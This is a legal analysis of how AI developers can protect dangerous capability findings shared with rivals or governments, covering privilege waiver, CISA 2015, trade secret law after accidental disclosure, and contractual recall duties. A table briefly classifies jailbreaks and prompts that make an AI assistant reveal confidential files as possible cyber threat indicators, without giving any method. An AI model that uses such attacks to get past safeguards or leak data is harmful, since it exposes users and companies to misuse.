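When A emails B under a sharing agreement, none of these provisions helps. Rule 502(b) does not apply because B is not a federal agency and the email is not part of a federal proceeding. No judge can issue an order under Rule 502(d) because the disclosure is not connected with a pending case. If someone sues later, an order in that lawsuit would cover only disclosures connected with it, not an email from the year before. Rule 502(e) does not apply either, because it also covers only disclosures in federal proceedings.

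A and B can still write a non-waiver clause into their contract. The clause would stop B from arguing, in a dispute with A, that A had given up its privilege, and it would give A some evidence that it meant to keep the material confidential. But a customer suing A or a state attorney general investigating A has not signed the contract and can ask a court to ignore the clause.

The court would then apply the ordinary law of waiver, which still governs disclosures that Rule 502 does not cover. Many judges would probably still ask whether A had been careful and had acted quickly, since most courts did so before the rule existed. A's precautions would therefore help somewhat, but A could not predict the result. The easiest precaution is to keep legal advice out of any file that engineers send to another company.

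### The common-interest doctrine

The nearest substitute for Rule 502 between companies is the common-interest doctrine, under which parties with a shared legal interest can exchange privileged material without waiving the privilege. It developed from cases in which several defendants, each with their own lawyer, prepared a joint defence. The four AI companies that subscribers sued in September 2026 are in roughly that position. If their lawyers exchange memos on how to answer the antitrust claim, the companies have a good argument that the memos remain privileged.

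The doctrine fits an exchange of capability findings much less well. It prevents a waiver but does not create a privilege, so it does not protect an evaluation report that was never privileged. The shared interest must also usually be legal, not merely commercial. A and B both want to avoid a catastrophe, and both would suffer if the public lost trust in AI, but a judge might well regard these as safety and business interests. A and B would have a better case if both faced the same reporting law and their lawyers were working together on how to comply with it.

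Courts also differ on whether the common-interest doctrine requires actual or expected litigation. New York's highest court held in *Ambac v. Countrywide* (2016) that the parties must face litigation or reasonably expect it, while some other courts accept a shared legal interest even when no litigation is expected. A written common-interest agreement helps show what the parties intended, but they can't create the required interest just by declaring it.

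### The statutory model for cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects privilege more directly. Under section 1504 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, a company does not waive any privilege or legal protection, "including trade secret protection", by providing "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" to the federal government. This protection requires no lawsuit or court order, and it covers deliberate sharing, which Rule 502(b) does not.

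The same section exempts shared material from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone request government records, and from similar state and local laws. Agencies must withhold the material, and a company can label it as its proprietary information. Agencies may use it only for listed purposes, such as identifying a security flaw or preventing a specific threat of death, and in general may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities. That last limit should reassure a developer that fears giving a regulator evidence against itself.

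The non-waiver rule covers only information given to the federal government. Section 1503 of the U.S. Code lets companies share the same kinds of information with each other, requires recipients to obey the sender's lawful restrictions, and contains the antitrust exemption that Felstead would copy for AI, but it has no non-waiver rule for these exchanges. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, by the law firm lawyer Brown (2026), lists protection of attorney-client privilege among the Act's benefits. A developer that read only such a list could easily assume that this protection also covers a report to a rival.

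To be protected by the Act, sharing must also meet three requirements set out in the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). The material must be an indicator or a defensive measure, the company must share it for a cybersecurity purpose, and the company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The Act does not protect sharing that fails these requirements, though such sharing may still be lawful. The departments treat forwarding as a separate act of sharing, so a recipient who forwards the material must meet the requirements again.

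### Which findings count as cyber threat indicators

An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, hostile probing of a network, or the harm caused by an incident. A vulnerability is any feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A cybersecurity threat is an unauthorised action that may harm an information system or the information on it. The table applies these definitions to some typical findings.

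| What the developer shares | Is it an indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Details of an unpatched flaw that the model found in widely used software | Yes | They describe a security vulnerability |
| Code from a test that exploits such a flaw | Yes | It shows how to exploit the vulnerability |
| A prompt that makes a company's AI assistant reveal confidential files | Probably | It defeats a control that protects information on a system |
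| The model's score on a set of hacking tasks | Doubtful | It describes an ability, not a particular flaw or attack |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon | Doubtful | It defeats a safeguard, but the danger is to people and not to a computer system |
| The results of a biology uplift study | No | They concern no information system |

The easy cases in the table closely resemble the departments' examples, which include a software publisher that reports a flaw in its product and a researcher who finds a way into an industrial control system. The definition doesn't require a human to have found the flaw. But attack code against a practice target might not qualify if the flaw exists only in the test.

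A benchmark score is harder to fit under the Act, which defines a threat as an action, because a model that could carry out an attack has not yet acted. A developer could argue that the score is necessary context for a vulnerability it is reporting, since the departments accept that background information can be part of an indicator. The argument is weaker if the developer sends only the score. A bare warning that a model can attack power grids may therefore have less protection than a report of one flaw, even though the warning is perhaps the most useful thing a government could learn.

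For jailbreaks, the main question is whether a filter that blocks weapons advice is a "security control". The developer could argue that it is, because the definition of a vulnerability, unlike that of a threat, does not require harm to an information system. The argument against is that the filter protects the public more than the computer it runs on. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only among the purposes for which the government may use indicators it has received, so that mention does not make a biology result an indicator.

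Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, reads the current wording of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act fairly broadly. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that it covers much of what AI requires, though he would add definitions for newer problems such as distillation attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Both focus mainly on cybersecurity, and even on Daniel's reading it would be difficult to apply the Act to a biological capability.

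### Expiry and short extensions

Congress enacted the Act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), citing federal guidance, dates the first lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and the second from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026. Brown notes that this extension was retroactive to the original expiry date. A company that shared an indicator in October 2025 was therefore eventually protected, but could not have relied on that protection at the time.

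The next extension did become law, as part of a temporary government funding bill. The Senate passed the bill on 8 August and the House approved it 370 to 48 on 1 September, as ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* reports. President Trump signed it the next day, according to Anews' *Trump signs spending bill to prevent US government shutdown* (2026). This moved the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026.

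A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants the law to bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The House included an extension through 2035 in its version of the annual defence bill, and 35 industry groups asked negotiators in November to keep it. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that by early December some lawmakers feared the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades, and that negotiators were considering attaching it to another temporary funding bill. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* describes talks on such a bill but no agreement as of 1 December, when the Act was still in force but due to expire in ten days. Democrats take control of the Senate in January,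 so Paul will lose the chair, which may make a long renewal easier.

The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Daniel has not seen much change in sharing, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. AI developers are closer to those organisations, because their exchanges are new. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry associations warned House leaders in July that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch vulnerabilities. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts named uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools voluntarily, in a November report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Before sending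 a finding to the government, a developer would want to know that the protection will not soon lapse.

### What the rules mean for the annex

If A's engineers wrote the annex as part of normal testing, it was never privileged, so A waived nothing by sending it to B by mistake. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit could ask A for it whether or not B had received it.

Suppose instead that the annex contains a page of legal advice on whether A must report the finding. Rule 502 does not apply, because A sent the page to a competitor outside any federal proceeding. The common-interest doctrine would help only if A could show that the two companies shared a legal interest in the advice, but A never meant to share it. The 2015 Act's non-waiver rule does not cover material sent to B. Even if A had sent the annex to a federal agency, the Act might not apply, since an elicitation method is not clearly an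 indicator and an accidental attachment serves no cybersecurity purpose. A could then rely on Rule 502(b) if it had been careful and acted promptly.

A non-waiver clause in the sharing agreement would improve A's position against B. It might also help persuade a judge that A had tried to keep the advice confidential. With or without the clause, A should write to B as soon as it notices the mistake, because delay would weaken its argument under almost any version of the law.

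But even if the non-waiver agreement worked completely, it would only keep one page of legal advice out of evidence. It preserves a legal position but does not stop anyone from knowing or copying the content. Everyone who read the annex would still know A's method, and all thirteen copies would still exist.

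## Trade secret law after an accidental disclosure

Most of a capability finding isn't privileged, so Developer A will probably turn to trade secret law if it wants to stop B from using the annex. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The owner doesn't have to register it and can sometimes enforce rights in it against people who never signed a contract. But the owner must prove that the information qualifies, and usually loses protection permanently once the information becomes public.

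### What counts as a trade secret

American trade secret law was mainly state law until 2016. Rowe (2007), in *Saving Trade Secret Disclosures on the Internet Through Sequential Preservation*, counted 44 states that had adopted all or part of a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Congress then passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets owners sue under federal law as well. The federal definition of a trade secret, in section 1839 of Title 18 of the United States Code (*Definitions*, 2021), covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

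The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which member states had to write into national law by June 2018, has similar requirements for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

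Neither law requires absolute secrecy, so A can give information to B in confidence and still have a trade secret. The table applies the requirements of secrecy and value to the four layers of a finding, assuming that A has taken reasonable measures.

| Layer | Is it secret? | Does it have value because it is secret? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the model has the capability | Yes before release; afterwards any competent tester may discover it | Some, if it shows rivals what A will soon sell or what is technically possible |
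| The measured result | Usually, since outsiders may not be able to reproduce the test | Some, because it shows rivals how far ahead A is |
| The elicitation method | Yes, unless it only combines published techniques | Probably, because it saves a rival the work of developing its own |
| The harmful output | Yes, unless the same material is already in the literature | Probably for attack code, doubtful for a biological weapon |

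### Whether a dangerous result has economic value

The annex has a good chance of qualifying as a trade secret. If A's engineers spent months working out how to elicit the capability, B can skip that work by reading a few pages. Even a list of failed attempts may be valuable. Rowe notes that the Uniform Act protects "negative information", or knowledge of what does not work, and the federal definition is probably broad enough to cover it too.

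A purely dangerous result is harder to fit within the definition of a trade secret. Working attack code has a market price, because both security companies and criminals pay for unknown software flaws. The federal definition refers to another person who can obtain economic value from the information and doesn't expressly require that person to be honest, but a judge might hesitate to base a property right on what criminals would pay. Instructions for a biological weapon have no lawful buyers, and a terrorist's interest in them isn't economic in the ordinary sense. The developer that ran the test could point out that it was expensive, but the law requires the information to be valuable because it is secret, and an expensive test can produce a result with no commercial value.

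A might argue instead that disclosure would hurt its business, for instance because customers would avoid a model known to be dangerous. That argument is stronger in Europe. According to the Directive's preamble, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder by undermining its business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. But under the preamble, the holder should also have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and hiding a danger from customers may not be one. Under the American definition, the value must come from other people not knowing something they could profit from, so embarrassment alone is a weak ground.

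### Knowledge acquired by accident or mistake

Reading a misdirected file is not in itself misappropriation, which means wrongfully acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court listed "accidental disclosure" among the fair and honest ways to discover a secret, as the Digital Media Law Project's *Publishing Trade Secrets* points out. The twelve people at B who opened the annex therefore did nothing unlawful by opening it.

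Later statutes limit what such a reader may do next. Under section 1839, a person misappropriates a trade secret by using or disclosing it without consent if, before "a material change of the position of the person", they knew or had reason to know that the information was a trade secret and that they had learned it by accident or mistake. California's version of the Uniform Act has almost the same rule, which the Supreme Court of California quotes in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003).

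"Reason to know" means that a recipient can't escape liability by ignoring obvious signs. A cover page marked "internal, do not send outside the company" would probably give B reason to know. Without such a sign, some of the annex's readers at B may have had no reason to suspect a mistake until A told them. A good notice therefore identifies the file and states that A sent it by mistake and regards it as a trade secret, so that B can hardly claim ignorance of either fact afterward.

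The notice has to arrive before B materially changes its position. The statute doesn't define this phrase, but the exception apparently protects people who innocently made commitments based on what they learned. If B has only tried the method for an afternoon, it can easily stop and has probably not changed its position. If B has spent two months and a large budget building a test suite around the method before A's notice arrives, it might have changed its position, in which case the accident rule would not make its continued use unlawful.

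A may have a better claim, though, under its sharing agreement with B. A separate part of section 1839 covers secrets acquired under circumstances that create a duty to keep them secret or limit their use, and it has no exception for a material change of position. If the agreement's duty of confidence covers attachments sent by mistake, B's spending would not excuse B. B's best defence would be consent, if the agreement permits use in safety evaluations. A judge might accept that defence for tests B ran before the notice, but much less readily for tests it ran afterwards.

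A may also have a claim against the contractor despite having no contract with it. A person misappropriates a secret by using or disclosing it when they know, or have reason to know, that it came through someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. If B owed A such a duty and the contractor could see that the annex came from A in confidence, the contractor must not use it. If the contractor could not tell this from the forwarded email, A needs to notify the contractor quickly, and it needs B to identify the contractor first. The accident rule is harder to apply to the contractor because B's employee forwarded the annex on purpose. A would have to argue that the rule still applies because the original disclosure was a mistake.

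The European Directive has no express rule on accidental disclosure. A person who uses or discloses a secret without consent acts unlawfully if they acquired it unlawfully, are breaching a confidentiality agreement or some other duty, or knew or should have known that it came from someone who was disclosing it unlawfully. These provisions could cover B and the contractor, but a stranger who receives a misdirected email may have breached no duty at all. A would then have to find a duty in national law, which may protect trade secrets more strongly than the Directive requires. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) describes markedly uneven protection across member states before the Directive, and A's position after an accidental disclosure could still depend on the country.

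### Weak precautions, independent discovery and reverse engineering

A loses its claim if it did not take reasonable measures to protect the secret. Courts don't expect every possible precaution. Rowe cites a case in which the Church of Scientology met the standard with locked cabinets, alarms, access logs, security staff and confidentiality agreements for everyone who saw its documents. One mistaken attachment probably doesn't show that A's measures were unreasonable. B would have a stronger argument if A kept the method in a folder open to the whole company, had made the same mistake before, or took weeks to ask for the annex back.

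Trade secret law does not protect even a well-kept secret against people who find the information themselves. Section 1839 does not count independent derivation or reverse engineering as improper means, and the Directive treats it as lawful to discover the information independently or to study or test a lawfully obtained product. B's evaluators may therefore develop the same elicitation method on their own, but after reading the annex they would have trouble proving that they had. B could protect itself by giving the work to staff who never opened the annex and keeping dated records of what they did.

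Reverse engineering matters more once a model is on sale, because anyone with access can test it. A developer may forbid such tests in its terms of service. Under the Directive's preamble, a contract can exclude reverse engineering, though national law may limit such contracts. A capability that customers notice in ordinary use will not stay secret for long, however, so trade secret law is most useful for findings about unreleased models and for methods that are hard to rediscover.

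### Secrets posted online

Publication can end the protection, even if the person who published the secret had no right to do so. The best-known dispute concerns the Content Scrambling System, which prevented people from copying films on DVDs. The DVD Copy Control Association licensed the system to manufacturers, who had to keep it confidential. In October 1999 DeCSS, a program that defeats the system, appeared online. The association believed that a Norwegian, Jon Johansen, had written it by reverse engineering a licensee's software in breach of a licence. Andrew Bunner, who wanted people to be able to play DVDs on Linux computers, posted a copy on his website.

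The film industry's lawyers learned of DeCSS on 25 October. In November they sent 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites took it down. By the time the association sued on 27 December, it had counted at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries that displayed the program or linked to it. Programmers responded by handing out copies at the courthouse and printing parts of the code on T-shirts.

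A trial judge nevertheless ordered Bunner and other defendants not to post the program. He reasoned that if posting a trade secret online ended its legal protection, thieves would have an incentive to post what they stole as quickly and widely as possible. An appeal court overturned the order on free speech grounds, and in 2003 the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the program still contained a trade secret, and sent the case back to the appeal court to decide whether the evidence supported that assumption.

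In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal held that the evidence did not justify a preliminary injunction against Bunner, who had posted a DVD decryption program online. The association couldn't show when he had posted it, or that the DVD encryption technology was still secret at that time. By the time the association sued, the people most interested in the program could already get it, and an injunction can't protect information that is no longer secret. The court added that posting information online does not automatically end its secrecy, for instance if the posting is so obscure or brief that competitors don't generally learn of it. It also stressed that its ruling was not a final decision on the merits.

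An earlier federal decision was less favourable to owners. Kamerzel's *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* reports that 69 pages of Scientology material became part of an open court file in a lawsuit the church had brought in 1991. Arnaldo Lerma, a former member, posted them online on 1 August 1995, two weeks before the file ceased to be public. The *Washington Post* used material from the file and the internet in an article, and the church's Religious Technology Center sued both Lerma and the newspaper. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the newspaper. According to a headnote in Operation Clambake's *Scientology Court Files*, the newspaper did nothing illegal or unethical by copying the texts from a public file or downloading them, even if they were trade secrets.

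FindLaw's *Confidential Trade Secret* quotes the judge's broader remark that a secret posted online is "effectively part of the public domain, impossible to retrieve". The 2004 California decision doesn't go that far, and the documents in Lerma's case had also been available at a courthouse. If A accidentally left the annex on an open server for an hour and the logs showed two visitors, A would have a fair argument under the California approach that the method was still secret. A would have almost no argument if a popular forum had reposted the file.

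Rowe proposes a test for the cases in between. If the information was a trade secret before it appeared online, a judge would consider how long it was exposed and how promptly the owner acted, how widely it spread, and whether the recipient had reason to know it was a trade secret. In her opening example, a software company gets stolen code removed from a members-only website within hours, but a visitor has already downloaded it and offers copies for $50. All three factors would favour the company against that visitor. Rowe criticises a 2001 Nevada statute with a similar aim, which preserves a secret posted online if the owner obtains an order for its removal within a reasonable time.

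Governments can expose secrets too. Rowe cites *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), in which the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had kept a company's trade secrets on its website for five months. A federal appeals court allowed the company's claim to proceed. A company might be compensated for such a disclosure, but if the secret were a dangerous method, five months would give anyone looking for it plenty of time to find it.

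### Injunctions, damages and seizure

A would most need an injunction, a court order not to use or disclose the secret. While a lawsuit is pending, A can get a preliminary injunction if it shows that it will probably win and that the harm it would suffer without the order outweighs the harm the order would cause B. European courts can also issue temporary orders. Under the Directive, they can let a defendant keep using a secret in return for a financial guarantee, but they cannot let the defendant disclose it.

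A court can also award damages. Under section 1836 of the United States Code's chapter *Protection of Trade Secrets*, these can cover A's actual loss and B's unjust gains, or they can be set at a reasonable royalty instead. If B acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. Under the Directive, a defendant owes damages only if it knew or should have known that it was acting unlawfully. A defendant that innocently received the secret from someone who disclosed it unlawfully, as the contractor may have done, can ask to pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction. The court may agree if an injunction would cause disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. The compensation can't exceed what a licence would have cost. A would argue that no licence fee is satisfactory for a secret way to get dangerous abilities out of a model.

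Section 1836 also allows American courts, in extraordinary circumstances, to order the seizure of a trade secret before hearing the other side. A must show, among other things, that the holder probably misappropriated the secret by improper means or conspired to do so. An honest recipient of a mistaken email has done neither, so A could hardly use this remedy against B. In Europe, a court that has found a violation can order the defendant to destroy or hand over files containing the secret and impose recurring fines for disobedience.

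A lawsuit could also expose the secret, because A has to explain it to the court. The Directive lets judges restrict who sees the documents and attends the hearings, but at least one person from each party and that party's lawyers must have full access.

### Publishers who did nothing unlawful

Free speech protections also limit what A can do if a journalist obtains the finding. The leading case is *Bartnicki v Vopper* (2001). During a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania high school, an unknown person illegally recorded a phone call between two union officials. Someone passed the tape on, and Vopper, a radio commentator, broadcast it. The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Constitution protected the broadcast, because a stranger's illegal act does not remove protection from speech about a matter of public concern.

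The ruling doesn't give the press a general right to publish trade secrets. The Michigan Bar Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court Review* (2002) notes that the Court said it did not need to decide whether the law could punish disclosures of trade secrets or purely private information. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Justices Breyer and O'Connor, whose votes were needed for a majority, considered the case a close call.

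The Supreme Court of California relied on this gap in 2003. It held that an injunction against Bunner would not violate free speech if the trade secret claim was sound, because DeCSS conveyed only technical information and added nothing to public debate about copying films. Bunner could still criticise the film industry without publishing the code. Justice Moreno agreed only that free speech does not rule out every preliminary injunction against publishing trade secrets. He considered this one censorship of a subject, thought the claim against Bunner plainly had no merit, and would have upheld the appeal court's decision to overturn the injunction. Other courts have protected publishers more. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused on free speech grounds to stop the publication of the carmaker's trade secrets.

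By this reasoning, a newspaper that lawfully received the annex could almost certainly report that A's model can attack power grids, since that is plainly a matter of public concern. A would have a better chance of stopping the paper from printing the elicitation method or working code, which resemble DeCSS. The newspaper might reply that readers can't judge the claim without some technical detail. European courts must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who was exercising freedom of expression or revealing misconduct to protect the public interest. American law separately gives some whistleblowers immunity.

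### An owner's remedy for a public danger

Trade secret law exists to reward innovation and maintain honest dealing between businesses, so damages depend on what A lost or the defendant gained. If a criminal uses a leaked output to shut down a hospital, A may have lost very little, and the patients can't sue under this law because they don't own the secret. A also doesn't have to act. It might decide not to sue B because it values their exchange of findings, or because a lawsuit would draw attention to the annex.

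Trade secret law also works best against the least dangerous recipients. The California Court of Appeal observed that the typical defendant is a competitor who wants to keep the secret from other competitors as much as the owner does. That describes B fairly well. The people who posted DeCSS, however, wanted everyone to have it. If a similar campaign spread a dangerous method, A could easily lose its trade secret before it got to court.

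Secrecy also depends on what people in the trade know. If every leading developer has independently discovered a way to elicit a biological capability, the method may no longer be anyone's trade secret, even though the public has never heard of it and could still misuse it. European judges may consider the public interest, including public safety, when choosing a remedy, so the method's danger could be a reason to grant an injunction, but only if the method still qualifies as a trade secret.

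## What a recall obligation requires of the recipient

A recall obligation requires the recipient, when notified, to stop using information, return or destroy it, and confirm that it has done so. Developer A can sue B under trade secret law, but even an urgent court order takes time, and B's employees could keep forwarding the annex while A waits. A recall obligation in their contract can make B act sooner. No AI developer appears to have published an agreement that includes one, so drafters would have to borrow from others who deal with misplaced documents, mainly officials who handle state secrets, lawyers, and companies that sign ordinary confidentiality contracts.

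The official version is the most detailed. American agencies call the problem "spillage", which DISA, the Pentagon's information technology agency, describes as a leak in which protected information moves to a lower level of classification or protection. A typical case is an email that carries a secret attachment to an unclassified computer. CNSS, the committee that sets security rules for the government's classified systems, lays down the minimum response in its *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008). The instruction also covers private computers, but if the owner has no government contract, officials follow the procedure only "to the extent practical". A would have just as little leverage over a recipient that had signed no agreement.

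### Giving notice

A recall starts when someone reports the mistake, usually the sender, though the recipient may notice first. Rule 4.4(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, the template for most states' rules of legal ethics, requires lawyers to tell the sender promptly when they receive a document connected with a client's case that they know or should know the other side sent by mistake. The model rule doesn't require them to stop reading or to return the document, though New Jersey's version does. Neither rule binds B's engineers, but a sharing agreement could impose the same duty on everyone who opens a shared file. Under such an agreement, the first of the twelve readers to wonder why a rival had sent its elicitation method would have had to ask the rival.

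The notice has to identify the annex without repeating its contents. A can give the file's name, the time of the email, the addresses it went to and the file's hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the contents. B can search for the hash without anyone reading the file. A subject line such as "Recall: how to get attack code out of our new model" would tell everyone who saw it what to look for. A separate CNSS policy requires agencies to protect information about a spill as well as the spilled material. A should therefore write only to a contact at B named in advance in the agreement, and let that person approach the twelve.

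A should send the notice within hours, even if it doesn't yet know how the mistake happened. Staff may be afraid to admit the error, and lawyers may want to settle the wording first. The agreement can reduce both delays by providing a standard form and stating that a notice is not an admission of fault, but it can't help if nobody notices the mistake.

### Stopping the spread and finding the copies

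B's contact then tells the readers to stop reading and forwarding the file, while an administrator blocks it in B's mail and document systems. Both could happen within an hour or two if B keeps someone on call. B should lock the copies before deleting any, because the files and logs show where the annex went. CNSS likewise tells agencies to contain a spill immediately but to consider whether they need to preserve evidence. The lock won't reach a printout, an offline phone or a file saved to a personal account, so B also depends on the twelve readers to do as it asks.

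Next, B has to search for copies. For a classified spill, CNSS requires a formal inquiry by a team that includes the information's owner and the responsible security managers. The team must find out which servers the information passed through, where it is now, and who had access to it. It must also ask whether further inquiry would increase the damage.

If B emailed its whole staff to ask who had seen a rival's annex on eliciting cyberattacks, everyone would learn that such a method existed. Two administrators could trace the thirteen known copies more discreetly, using the file's hash and the mail logs. B could give A a first list within two or three days and correct it later.

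Only B can deal with the contractor quickly, because A may not know who it is. The agreement should let B pass findings only to contractors who have accepted the same recall terms, and should hold B responsible if they don't comply. If this contractor hasn't accepted those terms, B can ask it to delete the annex, but A would have to rely on trade secret law to force the deletion.

### Copies that a file search misses

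Searching by hash finds only exact copies of the annex. It misses edited versions, copies saved in another format and paragraphs pasted into a chat. B therefore has to search the channels and project folders where the twelve readers work, and ask each reader what they wrote down.

Notes and software derived from the annex are harder to deal with. An engineer at B may have written a test script that carries out A's method in full without copying A's text, so the agreement has to define the recalled material broadly enough to include it. But some documents will mix A's method with B's own ideas, and B won't want to destroy its own work or show it to a competitor. B can cut out the passages that reveal the method, and a neutral reviewer can check the result if A doesn't trust B's editing.

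Automatic backups copy every mailbox on a schedule, so they contain the annex. Removing one file from a backup can be slow or technically impossible, so ordinary confidentiality contracts often let the recipient keep automatic backups until they expire, provided it keeps them confidential. Similarly, if classified information reaches a system that an agency controls, the spill procedure normally lets the agency isolate it and wait to sanitise the storage until the equipment leaves its control. An agreement between A and B could let B keep its backups until a fixed expiry date, but require B to delete the annex again if it restores a mailbox.

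AI assistants create copies that older contracts didn't anticipate. Suppose one of the twelve asked an assistant to summarise the annex. The text may now be in the chat history, the assistant's saved notes about the user and the supplier's logs. If the assistant also searches B's internal documents, it could quote the annex to colleagues who never received it. B can delete the annex from each of these places only if it knows they exist, and an outside supplier may keep logs for a period B doesn't control.

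The worst case is that B has already trained a model on the annex, since many AI companies collect internal documents and conversations as training data. B can remove the annex from a dataset before the next training run, but a model that has learned from it contains no file to delete. Developers can train a model to stop reproducing something, but it is hard to show that the knowledge is gone, and reverting to a version from before that training could be very expensive. Keeping shared findings out of training data is much easier, and an agreement could require this for every file A sends, whether or not A sent it by mistake.

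### Destruction and proof

Contracts often require the recipient to return or destroy the material. Return makes sense for a paper file or a memory stick. Returning an emailed document only creates another copy, so the sender will normally want the recipient to destroy its copies instead.

CNSS's options for destroying information range from the ordinary delete command to giving up the storage device. The choice depends on how sensitive the information is, what the owner requires, what the work would cost and whether the two organisations already have an agreement. The delete command often leaves the contents on the disk until something else overwrites them. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of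 effort". Recovery may still be possible with more effort, so A and B must decide whose effort they are worried about. A foreign intelligence service might search a disk for deleted fragments, but a curious colleague will not.

NIST's methods are called clear, purge and destroy. Clearing stops simple attempts at recovery, purging is meant to stop laboratory techniques, and destruction ruins the device itself. TechTarget lists shredding, smelting, pulverising and incinerating as ways to destroy a device. None of the three methods fits a document in a cloud service neatly, because B doesn't own the disks. NIST introduced "logical sanitization" in the 2025 revision to account for such storage. Another technique is cryptographic erase, in which the holder destroys the key to encrypted data and leaves the scrambled contents behind. If B received a method honestly, deleting it from every live system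 and from the deleted-items folders is probably enough. Working attack code may justify wiping the computers that held it.

B then certifies in writing what it has done, perhaps within ten working days. The previous edition of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Kissel, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2014) includes a sample certificate. According to Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, under the current edition an organisation should confirm that the erasure ran and, separately, that the data is gone. The certificate should record the device's maker, model and serial number and the method of erasure.

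Company A learns little from a certificate for one disk when B has thousands of accounts. A needs the names of the people who opened the annex, the places B searched, the copies it destroyed, the backups that remain, and the contractor's own statement. It also needs a list of what B couldn't check, such as personal phones. An officer who certifies that "all copies have been destroyed" can't know that this is true. A certificate that lists the gaps is more useful, because A can then decide whether to change its safeguards.

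Some laws forbid destroying certain records. An American company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant documents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets AI developers redact their published safety documents but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. If B has already described A's method in the full version of such a document, it can't simply erase the passage. The recall clause could let B's outside lawyers keep one sealed copy and release it only to a court or a public authority.

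### Checking the recipient

A will want to test the certificate, but B will refuse to let a rival's engineers search its mail. An independent auditor could examine B's logs and tell A only whether the certificate is accurate. Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) already uses a version of this arrangement for annual safety audits. It gives auditors access to unredacted documents but lets the developer restrict their notes and copies and require them to work on its premises. The same terms would suit a recall audit, which would have to begin within about a month, before B's logs expire.

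An auditor can find out whether B blocked the file when it said it did, whether anyone opened it afterwards, and whether the test script derived from it is still running. Even a thorough auditor can't find a photograph of a screen or see what an engineer remembers. The cost of an audit would be hard to justify for a benchmark score, but reasonable for a method that works on a model already on sale.

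Under the spill procedure, the inquiry ends with a final report that recommends how to prevent a recurrence. Most of those recommendations would be for A, the sender, because it made the mistake.

### What people remember

The remaining step is the ban on use, which applies to everyone who has read the annex and has no natural end. Ordinary confidentiality contracts sometimes weaken such a ban with a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use, for any purpose, information that its staff remember unaided, as long as they didn't memorise it deliberately. The clause usually grants no licence to patents or copyrights. Technology companies ask for these clauses because their engineers see confidential material from many partners and can't separate their own ideas from what they have read.

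A residuals clause, which lets a recipient use information its staff remember, would defeat most of the purpose of recalling the annex. An elicitation method that was hard to discover may be easy to describe, so an engineer could delete the file and still use the method from memory. An agreement on capability findings should exclude them from any residuals clause or limit the clause to general skill and experience.

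But if the clause is removed and one of B's twelve readers invents a similar test next year, A may suspect that it came from the annex. B could keep the readers off related work for a while, but they may be its best evaluators. Dated records would help B here, as they would against a trade secret claim. A time limit on the ban would also help, since methods become public and models change.

### When B needs the knowledge for its own tests

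The ban causes the most trouble when the information is useful for safety. Suppose the annex shows that A's model can write working attack code if testers set it up in a way that B has never tried, and B has a similar model on the market. A total ban would forbid B's managers from checking whether their own customers already have this ability, even though they now know how to check.

A total ban is easy to understand, and nobody has to judge whether a particular experiment is for safety or for profit. It also protects A's investment, which may make A more willing to share next time. B could still ask staff who never saw the annex to look for the ability, but they might need months to find a method, and the public would be using B's model all that time.

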